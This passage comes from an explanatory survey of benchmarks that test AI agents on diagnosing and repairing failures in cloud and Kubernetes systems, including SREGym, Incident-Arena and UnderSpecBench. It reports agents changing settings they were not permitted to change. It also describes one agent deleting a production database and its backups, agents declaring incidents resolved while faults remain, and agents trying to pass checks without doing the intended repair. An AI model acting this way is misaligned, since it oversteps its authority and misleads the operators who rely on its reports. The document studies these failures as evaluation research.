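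Good evidence doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either. *Diviner* (2026) presents an agent for diagnosing incidents in large-scale infrastructure and scores its reports separately for correctness and for how well the cited evidence supports them. The agent found the exact cause in 45% of cases and a useful direction in 60%, while its average evidence score was 80%.

### Following the fault from service to service

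Failures in cloud systems spread from one service to another. A database that rejects new data can make the order service fail, then the payment service, and the first alert may come from the checkout page. A full diagnosis explains each link in this chain, and several benchmarks now grade agents on the individual links.

OpenRCA 2.0, a 2026 successor to OpenRCA, uses the known injected fault and the telemetry to reconstruct the path along which the failure spread. As Lu and colleagues report, its agents scored 76.0% for naming a correct root-cause service, but only 61.5% for following a verified path to it. Lu and colleagues did something similar for their 500 incidents. They drew the true path of each fault as a set of links between services, had two reviewers check it, and compared it with the path the agent reported:

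link score = 2 × correct links ÷ (links reported + true links)

In an invented incident, a fault passes from the database to orders, from orders to payment and from payment to checkout. An agent that reports only the first two of these three links scores 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.8. An agent that correctly identifies the database as the source but reports only a direct link from it to checkout scores 0.

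With a stronger model, the agents found the faulty service more often but were barely better at tracing the path from the fault to the alert. In the same harness, Qwen3.5-plus named the right service in 79.2% of incidents and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 90.0%. On the incidents they got right, Qwen's link score was 0.66 and Sonnet's was 0.67. Sonnet's advantage was largest on long chains. When the fault was four links from the alert, Sonnet was right 96.8% of the time and Qwen 66.0%.

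The paths come from the agents' final reports, so a low link score may sometimes reflect a careless summary of a sound investigation. But the failed runs suggest that many agents do confuse the direction of a fault. Lu and colleagues read all 50 of Sonnet's failures and found that in 86% it had misread telemetry in a way that could make it confuse the service making a request with the one answering it. In 54% it had claimed a link between two services without testing it. They then built a prototype with separate components to ground the agent's diagnosis in evidence and to verify it. On two other benchmarks, the prototype raised the share of correct answers by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

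### Recorded cases that are too easy

A high score on recorded incidents shows diagnostic skill only if the faulty service was not obvious. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that in most cases from popular collections of these incidents, the faulty service also had the most prominent symptoms. An agent that blames the service with the most prominent symptoms would do well on these collections without understanding how faults spread.

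*Free to Look, Free to Reason* found other defects. It screened 542 recorded cases and kept 348. The cases it dropped included 69 where the system was already misbehaving before the fault and 56 where the recording contained no evidence of the fault. In one collection, the testers had injected faults into only five services of each system, so an agent that knew this could score 20% by guessing.

Most of these tests also always contain a fault, which is a weakness. ITBench-AA gives the agent an incident every time, so it can't measure false alarms, which three of AIOpsLab's four agents raised. *Causely* (2026) was written by the vendor of the product it tests, but its design is useful. It runs the same application twice, once with a defect that makes the payment service reject every transaction and once without. An agent asked about the system's health passes the second run only if it reports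 no active incident. More benchmarks should include healthy systems, since agents on call would spend most of their time watching them.

### Snapshots compared with live systems

Snapshots are easier to run than live tests. In a live test, the tester has to install a clean system, warm it up with traffic, inject the fault, check that it took effect, let the agent finish and restore everything, then repeat all of this for each attempt by each agent. A Cloud-OpsBench case averages less than nine megabytes, and hundreds of agents can work on copies of it at once.

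Recorded incidents also allow fairer comparisons between agents. The same injected fault can be severe in one live run and mild in the next, depending on traffic and where Kubernetes places the pods, so an agent that does better may have had an easier run. With a snapshot, every agent has access to the same evidence. Testers can also list in advance every observation that would prove the cause, which makes measures like evidence closure practical.

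An agent diagnosing a recorded incident can only run queries whose results were saved. In Cloud-OpsBench, any other query returns an error or an empty result. A snapshot of the Google outage would help an agent find the corrupt image only if whoever made it had saved download attempts from both Europe and the US. Wang and colleagues also leave out simultaneous faults and faults that need months of history or later observations to diagnose. Real incidents include both.

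An agent working from a snapshot can't do damage such as overloading a struggling database with queries, restarting the wrong pod or destroying a log that someone else needs. Its score therefore doesn't show whether anyone should give it permission to work on a live cluster, and may make it look better than it would on one.

Scoring a diagnosis from recorded incidents may underestimate an agent's ability, because engineers often learn what is wrong by changing something and watching what happens, which an agent can't do with saved files. Agents can learn this way on a live system, and retries made STRATUS far more successful on AIOpsLab.

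## Diagnosis and repair on a noisy live system: SREGym

SREGym puts agents on a running cluster, where they can try a change and see its effect. Clark and colleagues, a group led from the University of Illinois, released it in May 2026, and it now has 90 problems. Most earlier live tests injected one fault into an otherwise undisturbed system. SREGym adds operating system and hardware faults, combines several faults in one incident, and can run unrelated disturbances in the background. The agent has up to 30 minutes to diagnose and fix the problem.

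### How a problem is built

Anyone who writes a new problem must specify the application to install, the faults to inject, a check on the agent's diagnosis and a check on its repair. In one example, the application simulates satellite orbits and writes them to a database called TiDB. The fault is a typo in the specification of the program that manages the database. The image name ends in `tidb-operatorr`, with an extra r, so Kubernetes cannot download the image.

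The agent can run any command in kubectl, the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes, and can query metrics, logs and traces. It calls a submit function when it has an answer. The steps in between are up to the agent, so general coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can take the test alongside STRATUS, which was built for this work.

Some of SREGym's faults are in the application, such as a missing setting or a wrong database password. Others are in Kubernetes specifications, in the programs that manage databases, in the operating system's kernel (its core) or on the disk, where SREGym simulates unreadable sectors. Clark and colleagues count 3,623 sensible combinations of fault and location, of which the 90 problems use 2.5%. They would like to train agents on the rest, which would make high scores on the 90 weaker evidence that agents can handle unfamiliar kinds of fault.

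In the noisy runs, SREGym picks two disturbances at random every five minutes, and each lasts two minutes. They are pod crashes and bursts of heavy load on a machine, passing problems that engineers learn to ignore in a busy system. Real noise is more varied, and Clark and colleagues list odd surges in traffic, partial network failures and slow leaks of memory or disk space among the things they don't yet simulate.

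### Concurrent, correlated and metastable failures

Real incidents often involve more than one fault. In one of SREGym's concurrent failures, two mistakes affect the SocialNetwork application at the same time. One prevents a monitoring pod from starting, and the other makes users' requests fail. A good agent fixes the failing requests first, because users never see the monitoring tool.

Failures are correlated when several components fail because of something they share. If a machine's disk goes bad, every database on that machine may crash, followed by the services that depend on those databases. An engineer who treats these as separate faults can spend hours on them without looking at the disk.

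A metastable failure begins with a temporary trigger and continues after the trigger has gone. Clark and colleagues demonstrate one with the HotelReservation application, whose services call each other over the network:

1. They set the services to give up on a call after 50 milliseconds and to retry up to 30 times.
2. They send 3,000 user requests per second, enough to leave the system little spare capacity.
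3. They briefly put the processors under extra load. Replies now take longer than 50 milliseconds, so the calls time out and the services all retry at once.

If each user request needs only one call between services and every call uses all its retries, the receiving service gets up to 3,000 × 31 = 93,000 calls per second. The overload continues after the extra processor load ends. The service runs at full capacity, but its replies still arrive after the callers have given up on them, and each late reply leads to another retry.

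SREGym's metastable problems combine a trigger with a hidden constraint, such as a cap on processor time or memory. The cap produces no errors of its own, and an agent finds it only by reading the specification. According to Clark and colleagues, fixing the trigger alone does not end the failure. The intended repair is to lift the cap and restart the application, which clears the backlog. On ITBench, restarts let STRATUS pass problems without fixing the defect, but in these SREGym problems a restart is part of the intended repair.

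### Two verifiers

A verifier is the program or judge that decides whether an answer or a repair passes. SREGym has one for each.

The agent describes the cause in its own words, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the description with a record of the fault that SREGym injected. The model answers nine yes-or-no questions:

| Group | What the judge asks about the diagnosis |
|---|---|
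| Location | Does it name the faulty component? Does it separate that component from others that failed as a result? Does it avoid naming a healthy component as the origin? |
| Mechanism | Does it identify the injected mechanism, such as a wrong port? Does it give concrete details, such as the wrong value? Does it avoid naming an unrelated type of fault? |
| Scope | Does it avoid blaming uninvolved components? Does it include all the components that contributed or suffered? Does it describe the impact correctly? |

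Each group counts for a third of the score, and an agent needs seven yes answers out of nine to pass. An agent that names the right component but the wrong mechanism gets three no answers and fails. One that gets everything right but also names an unrelated component as a contributor gets one no answer and still passes, whereas ITBench-AA would halve its score on an incident with a single cause. With the checklist, agents also don't have to guess the exact label in an answer key, a requirement that lost them marks in AIOpsLab.

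Clark and colleagues report that the judge was reliable in practice, but they call it a best-available approximation because a model's verdicts vary more than a program's. Sonnet 4.6 is also the model in two of the four agents they tested, so as a judge it could favour diagnoses worded like its own. Codex, which runs an OpenAI model, scored almost as well on diagnosis as Claude Code, so the results show no large bias of that kind.

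The repair verifier is a program that checks the live system to confirm that the application is healthy or that the fault is gone. For metastable problems, it keeps checking for a while in case the system relapses. End-to-end success requires a correct diagnosis and a working repair in the same run.

### Results with and without noise

Clark and colleagues tested the harnesses STRATUS, Claude Code and Codex. They ran STRATUS with two models, Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each of the four combinations of harness and model attempted every problem three times without noise and three times with it, for 270 runs in each condition. Each cell of the table gives the pass rate without noise, then the rate with noise.

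| Agent | Diagnosis | Repair | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Claude Code's end-to-end successes fell from 164 to 145. For one agent, that drop could be partly luck, but all four got worse at diagnosis under noise, three of them by about ten points. Noise affected repair less, except for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, which spent longer investigating and often ran out of time.

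Clark and colleagues read the records of the runs and found that all the agents were greedy, meaning they treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In one problem, the front end of an online shop was missing a setting, but STRATUS and Claude Code did not look at the front end in any run. STRATUS settled on a low memory limit in a different component, but raising the limit did not fix the shop. Claude Code settled on the software that collects traces.

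Agents sometimes set aside the right evidence. In another problem, someone had changed a database password, and a service kept crashing because it could not log in. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory, even though they had seen the network connection to the database succeed and the login fail, as would happen with a wrong password. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause, then went back to blaming memory.

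Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes much the same thing from real incidents in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026). Palcuie finds AI superhuman at observing logs and traces but poor at telling causes from things that merely happened at the same time. Clark and colleagues say a human engineer would pursue several hypotheses at once, but the DockerHub detour at Google suggests that human engineers don't always do this.

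### Unfamiliar failures

Of the 90 problems, 34 come from AIOpsLab and ITBench, and 43 are new problems that resemble them. The other 13 involve types of failure that the older benchmarks lack, such as hardware faults and metastable failures. The table shows end-to-end success without noise.

| Agent | From older benchmarks | Similar to them | New types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
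| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |

The last column is shaky because it rests on only 39 runs per agent. With noise, Claude Code's rate on the new types rose from 28.2% (11 runs) to 48.7% (19 runs), and it is hard to see why random disturbances would help. Still, the fall from the familiar problems to the new ones is too large and too consistent across agents to be due to chance.

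The agents did worst on the disk problem. SREGym made a machine's storage occasionally return errors when programs read files, and the MongoDB databases on that machine crashed with the message "read: input/output error". In nine runs without noise, three each for STRATUS, Claude Code and Codex, no diagnosis scored above 0.22, and none got a single yes on mechanism. The agents blamed dropped connections from a cache, users overloading the cache, or an application that handled errors badly. None proposed checking the kernel's messages or the disk's health report, which Clark and colleagues call standard steps. The health report might have shown a sound disk, though, because the errors were simulated.

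Agents did a little better on the metastable problems. They usually found the trigger, because it shows up in traces. They almost never found the hidden cap, and no agent in any run explained how the two worked together. Codex found the cap once, but then dismissed the trigger as a side effect. Agents sometimes restored the service by correcting the trigger and restarting everything.

One agent's diagnosis was specific but wrong. The fault was a setting that made programs stop too often to clear unused memory, in a system with little spare capacity. The agent saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two services and concluded that a network rule was delaying traffic by about 150 milliseconds in each direction. It tried to remove the rule, which did not exist, and never restarted the programs that were causing the delay. An engineer who read only the report would have found a precise mechanism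 with numbers that added up, but listing the network rules on the pod would have exposed the mistake.

### Working repairs with wrong explanations

STRATUS and Flash had already repaired AIOpsLab faults that they couldn't classify. SREGym has enough runs to measure how often this happens. Let D mean that the diagnosis was right and M that the repair worked. P(M | D) is then the share of repairs that worked after a right diagnosis, and P(M | not D) the share that worked after a wrong one. These are the figures without noise:

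| Agent | P(M given D) | P(M given not D) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

Clark and colleagues take the gap between the columns as a sign that a correct diagnosis guides the repair. It probably does, but agents will also do better at both diagnosing and repairing easier problems, so the gap overstates how much the diagnosis itself helps.

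SREGym describes two ways a repair could follow a wrong diagnosis. An agent may recognise a symptom and apply a remedy that usually works, without knowing the cause. Or it may notice that the failure persists, drop its first idea and try another. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. Under noise, it averaged only 1.6 after a wrong diagnosis, and its success rate in those cases fell from 62% to 44%.

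The agent gives its diagnosis before it repairs anything, and the judge scores that diagnosis. An agent that corrects itself during the repair may end up with a better explanation, so it is worth asking again afterward.

A working repair is only weak evidence that the agent's explanation of the incident was right. Out of every 100 incidents without noise, Claude Code diagnosed about 73 correctly and repaired 61 of them. It also repaired 15 of the 27 it misdiagnosed, so about one in five of its 76 working repairs came with a wrong explanation. Seeing the repair work should therefore raise a person's confidence in the explanation only from 73% to 80%.

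On the 13 unfamiliar problems, Claude Code's diagnosis was no more likely to be right when its repair worked. It repaired the system in 29 of 39 runs, and its diagnosis was right in 11 of those 29 (38%), the same rate as across all 39 runs. The sample is small, but unfamiliar incidents are where a supervisor would most want to trust the agent's explanation.

A wrong explanation may cause harm after the repair. Engineers usually do longer-term work to stop the problem coming back, and they could spend that effort on a component that was never at fault.

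The same numbers show why a careful reviewer might come under pressure. A reviewer who spotted every wrong diagnosis and refused the repair that went with it would block, per 100 incidents, about 13 repairs that were going to fail and 15 that were going to work. The service would recover in 61 cases instead of 76. Blocking bad repairs is still valuable, since a failed repair can make an outage worse, and the reviewer could send the agent back to look again. But a company that judges its operations by how often and how fast service returns would see the reviewer's insistence on a correct explanation as a hindrance.

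### Newer models on SREGym-Lite

These results all come from early-2026 models. Newer models have been tested on SREGym-Lite, a smaller selection of the faults. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected the best end-to-end score published for each model by 15 October, when SREGym-Lite had 17 faults.

| Model | Harness | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 45.1% |
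| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | CloudThinker | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Devin Oncall | 85.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Devin Oncall | 94.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Devin Oncall | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Devin Oncall | 100% |

Devin Oncall is a product of the coding company Cognition, which ran the Devin tests itself. The other scores come from SREGym's public leaderboard, where CloudThinker also reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra, so Cognition isn't the only source for the top result. The harness differs from row to row, so the table is a poor guide to which model is better. It does show that SREGym-Lite is now too easy to measure further improvement in the best agents.

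In the November 2026 version of their paper, Clark and colleagues say that the risk of agents displacing junior operations staff is distant, because even frontier agents struggle with realistic failures. They base this on the results of Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The Lite scores make the risk look much closer. It is harder to say how close, because 17 faults are a small sample and SREGym's largest application has 40 services, while companies such as Netflix and Uber run thousands. Clark and colleagues consider a high score necessary but not sufficient for giving an agent access to a real system.

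Part of the diagnosis score may not need a capable agent. Su, Pial and colleagues (2026), who include several of SREGym's developers, tried an older set of 21 Lite faults without any agent in *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*. An ordinary program gathered the state of the cluster and summarised the warning signs. A model called Jev, which can only choose among answers supplied to it, then picked the likely source and the best evidence. This method passed 80 of 105 diagnoses (76%) in a median time of 14.6 seconds, and Jev's share of the cost was about 15 cents for the whole experiment.

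In one of these faults, pods ran out of memory because a webhook, a program that can alter each new pod as Kubernetes creates it, had cut their limit from 256 mebibytes to 16. The gathering program detected that the pods differed from their specification and found the webhook that matched them. Jev only had to select this item from a list of 26. The people who wrote the gathering program knew what kinds of fault SREGym contains, so the method might do worse on an unfamiliar cluster. Its results were at least predictable, since every fault passed in all five attempts or failed in all five. A team could use such a record to decide which faults to keep for its own engineers.

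Real systems are harder for agents than these tests. Rachleff and colleagues, who have an incentive to present agents favorably, write that agents in production still stop at the first plausible cause until an engineer tells them to dig deeper. To address this, Cognition uses a second agent to review the first agent's reasoning for errors such as mistaking a coincidence for a cause. At RV Tech, a Cognition customer and joint venture of Rivian and Volkswagen, engineers review Devin's analysis instead of doing the first investigation by hand. At Reducto, another customer, Devin often fixes medium-severity problems before it pages anyone, so engineers get the explanation after the system has changed.

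## Checking that a repair holds and stays within limits

With the right harness, GPT-6 Astra diagnosed and repaired every fault on SREGym-Lite. On Incident-Arena, a benchmark released in October 2026, the same model passed 59% of its runs. The faults, the harness and the definition of success all differ between the two. Incident-Arena's verifier measures the service while users keep sending requests. It also checks three things that a healthy dashboard would not show: whether the repair survives a restart, whether the agent changed only the settings it was allowed to change, and whether the data are intact.

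### How Incident-Arena tests a repair

The developers wrote 20 tasks around open-source software of the kind organisations use, whereas most earlier tests used small online shops made for practice. Thirteen tasks use a workplace chat system similar to Slack, with 35 application pods. Six use a business management system built on Frappe, and one uses an online shop.

For each run, a program creates a new Kubernetes cluster, installs the application, plants one to three faults and starts a steady load of simulated user requests. The agent works from its own pod, where it can look up metrics and logs. It has one hour and a limited number of steps, and it ends the run by declaring the incident over.

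Some faults are wrong settings, some change the state of the running system, for example by switching a database to read-only, and a few are bugs in a program's image. In 15 of the 20 tasks the problem appears only under load, and 12 tasks have more than one fault.

The tasks give agents three levels of access:

- Confined: the agent can change the application only through its administrative interfaces.
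- Shell-visible: it can also inspect selected application pods from the inside.
- Build-capable: it can edit the source code of one chosen service and rebuild it.

Each task also has a list of settings the agent may change, some with an upper or lower limit. The interfaces allow some changes that are not on the list, and the verifier fails the run afterwards. So the list is closer to a company policy than to technical permissions, because an agent can break it.

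The verifier has two gates, and a run must pass both. For the outcome gate, traffic continues after the agent declares the incident over, and the service's measurements must be within set bounds. The safety gate covers the restart, the permitted list and the data, and an agent can also fail it by leaving a planted fault in place.

The developers tested the verifier on every task with a scripted repair, which should pass, and an agent that does nothing, which should fail. Both gave the expected result on all 20 tasks, so every task can be solved and none passes without a repair. The verifier also accepts some alternative repairs, since 73 runs passed without all the steps in the scripted one, but this doesn't prove that it accepts every good repair.

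In a modified version of one Frappe task, an outside process that the agent could not reach restored the database fault about once per second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved. Each time, a test write to the database had happened to succeed before the fault returned. The outcome gate failed all 11 runs. On the normal version of the task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. One successful test soon after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair will hold, for the agent or its supervisor.

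### One task from fault to verdict

In one of the chat tasks, users can't send messages because the developers have planted two faults. They have switched on a strict mode for the check that decides whether a user belongs to a channel, and they have made the channel service's connection pool too small. The pool is a fixed set of open database connections that the service's requests share, and the task's name gives its size as 16. Strict mode presumably makes the service do more database work for each message, and 16 connections are too few under load.

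An agent that reads the logs can find the strict mode, switch it off and see messages go through again. If it then declares the incident over, it passes the outcome gate because the service works under the current traffic, but it fails the safety gate because the pool is still below the task's required minimum. Messages could fail again the next time someone switches strict mode on.

All 150 runs on this task passed the outcome gate, but only 15 passed the safety gate. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both in 7 of its 15 runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Only about 13% of the runs included every step of the scripted repair. A pool of 16 may look sensible to anyone who doesn't know how much load the service must handle.

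Restoring messaging first, as these agents did, and leaving the pool until morning is reasonable only if somebody knows that the pool still needs attention. Google's review of its own outage also recommends recovery first and the full explanation later. But an agent that has declared the incident over gives nobody a reason to check the pool.

Across all 20 tasks, 2,129 runs passed the outcome gate, and 990 of them (46%) failed the safety gate. A supervisor who approved every repair that brought the service back would have accepted almost as many unsafe repairs as safe ones. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop on 12 infrastructure tasks. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on cleaning up.

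### Scores by model

The developers ran ten models, each in a coding harness such as Codex or Claude Code. They ran each task three times at every reasoning-effort setting a model offers, for a total of 3,000 runs. The table averages over the settings. The interval shows how much the score could change with a different selection of similar tasks.

| Model | Pass rate | 95% interval | Three passes in a row | Cost per run |
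|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 43–74% | 41% | $3.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 39–69% | 35% | $2.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 30–59% | 24% | $3.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | 26–53% | 17% | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 24–52% | 18% | $2.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 23–49% | 15% | $2.30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% | 20–42% | 10% | $1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28% | 17–40% | 9% | $1.14 |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | 15–39% | 10% | $6.27 |
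| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26% | 14–38% | 9% | $1.49 |

The best single configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort setting, scored 64.3% in the developers' summary but 60% in their task-by-task chart. Their totals also disagree. The pass rates in the table add up to 1,139 passes, or 38%, but the developers count 1,948 failures in their failure analysis, which would leave only 35% as passes. The 38% is the better figure for overall success because it matches the results for each task. The counts of failures by type are based on the 1,948 failures.

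The column for three passes in a row matters to a company that wants an agent to cover the night shift. If an agent passes a task with probability p, it passes three times in a row with probability p³, and the column averages this over the 20 tasks. An agent that passed each task 59% of the time would score 0.59³, or about 21%. GPT-6 Astra scores 41% because its pass rate varies widely between tasks. It passed three tasks in all 15 runs and four in none.

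More reasoning effort hardly helped. Eight of the models have five effort settings, with 480 runs at each. The pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost per run more than doubled, from $1.46 to $3.38. The 95% interval for the change in pass rate is −4.8 to +13.8 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero.

These scores rest on only 20 tasks, 13 of which use the same chat system. The intervals of the two best models overlap so much that other tasks could easily change their order. All the Frappe tasks have two faults planted in the running system, while most of the chat tasks have wrong settings that cause trouble only under load, so the results can't show whether the application or the type of fault made a task hard. Refusals count as failures, so the scores don't separate unwillingness from inability. Limits imposed by its provider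 also hampered Muse Spark, and more than a third of its failures were runs that never ended with a declaration. The developers also found runs in which agents tried to pass the checks without doing the intended repair, though the developers' AI judges disagreed widely about how often this happened.

### How the repairs failed

A single run can fail for several reasons, so the numbers below add up to more than 1,948.

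| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| A planted fault, or the damage it had done, was still there | 809 |
| The repair held at first but would not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared the incident over while the service was still out of bounds | 756 |
| The agent changed a setting that the task did not permit | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps without a declaration | 317 |

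Agents that left a fault in place had often repaired only part of the problem. In the 12 tasks with several faults, 595 runs included some but not all of the scripted repair. Only 15 of these runs passed, but in 549 the agent declared the incident over without indicating that anything was missing.

It is easy to make a repair in Kubernetes that doesn't last, because a running program can differ from its written specification. If an engineer changes a value only in the running program, a restart brings the old value back.

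The developers had a detailed record for 439 of the 448 failures in which the agent made changes outside the permitted list. In most of these (261), the agent had changed a part of the system unrelated to the fault. In 70 it had changed a neighbouring setting in the right part, and in 57 it had changed the right setting by too much. The other 51 involved protected settings of the PostgreSQL database server.

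A company could stop most of these changes with ordinary permissions, without a person judging each one, by giving the agent an interface that rejects any setting not on the list or any value out of range. This would keep the agent from doing harm outside its area but wouldn't necessarily make its repair work. Someone would also have to know in advance which settings a repair may need, which is easier for a test with a planted fault than for an unfamiliar outage.

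Models with similar scores failed in different ways. When the developers assigned each failure to a single class, 32% of GPT-6 Astra's failures were runs without a declaration and 9% were changes off the list, compared with 13% and 20% for Claude Opus 5.5. Off-list changes made up about 30% of the failures of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.7. When an agent runs out of time, the person who takes over the outage knows it isn't fixed, but an agent that changes an unrelated part of the system may create a second problem where nobody is looking. A company choosing between Astra and Opus 5.5 would learn more from this difference than from the five-point gap in their pass rates.

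### Knowing when to stop

Agents usually found the right repair quickly, taking the first correct step after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of the runs with a usable record, they completed every step of the scripted repair. However, only 59% of the runs with a completed repair passed, and the other 672 failed.

In 340 of these, the service had not recovered when the verifier measured it. Sometimes a backlog was still draining or a restart was still in progress. More often the agent had not cleared damage left by the fault, such as unprocessed jobs or duplicate records. Another 329 failed a safety check, most often because the agent kept making changes. In 145 of them it moved a scheduled maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe, and in 38 it raised a connection pool above its upper limit after setting it correctly.

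Agents that made no further changes after completing the repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that did. Agents that declared they were done within two minutes passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that waited ten minutes or more. The second gap doesn't show that declaring quickly causes success, because an agent is more likely to keep working if the service still looks unhealthy, and such runs would fail more often anyway. When the developers compared runs within the same task, the quick declarers still did better on 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, by 20 points on average. This controls for differences in difficulty between tasks, but not between runs of the same task.

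The developers conclude that agents should test the service under load and otherwise leave a finished repair alone. Extra reasoning may have helped so little partly because the agent had already made the full scripted repair in about a third of the failures. A person no better than the agent at diagnosis could still help by keeping the incident open for a while, watching the measurements and blocking further changes made without a reason. Google's rule that only the operations team may change the system during an incident prevents the same kind of meddling by people.

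### Correct diagnoses followed by wrong actions

SREGym showed that agents can repair a system they have misdiagnosed. Models can also name the right fault and then propose the wrong repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, R2Act, that measures how often this happens.

The test uses 302 recorded incidents from Online Boutique, a practice online shop. Chaos Mesh was used to inject eight types of fault into six of the shop's services, and telemetry was recorded before, during and after each fault. Incomplete recordings were discarded. A model reads the recording of an incident and submits a diagnosis and a repair plan. The plan has to name one of seven operations, such as a restart or a configuration rollback, and the object to apply it to. Some operations need more detail, such as a new memory limit.

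In one incident, the injected fault disrupts the shopping cart service's DNS, the system that translates service names into network addresses. The correct diagnosis is a DNS fault in `cartservice`, and the valid plan is to repair its name resolution. Restarting the service would be invalid because the new pods would hit the same fault.

If C means that both the service and the type of fault are right, and V that the plan is valid, the rate of wrong actions after a correct diagnosis is

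E = 1 − P(V given C)

E ranged from 39.5% to 62.0% for five models that could retrieve reference material, and from 59.1% to 75.3% without retrieval. The best of the five, a version of GLM, correctly diagnosed 99.7% of the incidents and proposed a valid repair for 60.3%.

Of the invalid plans, 67.9% used the wrong operation and only 1.3% applied the right operation to the wrong object. All five models did well on overloaded processors, failed pods and slow networks, which are fixed by adding pods or restarting, but scored zero on the two types of DNS fault.

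Every model scored zero on DNS faults, which suggests that the grading was partly responsible. Qi and colleagues explain that the models' plans for these faults often left out a required detail, the dependency whose name resolution needed repair. An agent on a live cluster would probably get an error message and add it. DNS faults make up 96 of the 302 incidents. Of the other 206, the version of Qwen tested proposed a valid repair for 146, or 71%.

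All 146 of Qwen's valid plans restored the service when run on a live cluster with the same faults. But a recovery counted only if the plan was already on the valid list, so the experiment can't show how many "invalid" plans would have worked too. An ordinary repair also can't remove a DNS fault that Chaos Mesh keeps causing.

These weaknesses make 39.5–62.0% a poor estimate of how often agents choose bad repairs in practice. On SREGym, where agents could try a change and see what happened, Claude Code's repairs worked 84% of the time after a correct diagnosis. In these studies, though, a correct diagnosis did not guarantee a good repair. Qi and colleagues also gave the correct diagnosis of every incident to a simple rule that maps each type of fault to an operation, and 40% of the resulting plans were invalid. A reviewer who has checked an agent's diagnosis therefore still has to check its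 proposed repair.

### Unclear instructions

Incident-Arena tells the agent which settings it may change. But in everyday work, a person gives the agent a short instruction and assumes it will understand the limits. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a 2026 case at the company PocketOS. A coding agent was reportedly working on a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it deleted the company's production database and its backups.

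To measure how often agents overstep in this way, they built UnderSpecBench, with 69 routine operations tasks such as deleting old branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based each task on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. The test system and the correct action stay the same, and only the wording of the instruction changes:

- Intent has four levels, from a fully stated action to one the agent has to infer.
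- Target has four levels, from the object's full name to a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects.
- Blast radius, meaning how far a mistake would spread, has two levels: a contained development system, or a shared or production one.

That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 instructions in all. The agents ran in isolated containers with confirmation prompts switched off, and a program compared the system before and after each run. A run is a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing else. The agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object, acted more broadly than necessary, or both. In the remaining runs, the agent neither succeeded safely nor overstepped, and often asked a question instead.

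| Agent | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

The main result of Ji and colleagues is that agents overstepped in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Codex, for example, overstepped in 32.6% of all runs and acted without overstepping in 15.5%, which gives 32.6 ÷ (32.6 + 15.5), or 67.8%. Out of all runs, including those in which the agent didn't act, the agents overstepped in 27.0–46.3%. The researchers made the instructions vague on purpose, so neither range predicts how often an agent would overstep in ordinary use.

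Vagueness about the target hurt results the most. When the instruction named the exact object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. When the target was vaguest, only 8.6% were, and the agent changed the wrong object in 75.1%. Vague intent mattered less, because an agent that knows which object the user means can often work out what the user wants done.

Agents acted almost as often on shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%). A supervisor could not rely on these agents to be more careful when a mistake would do more damage, or to ask before making dangerous changes.

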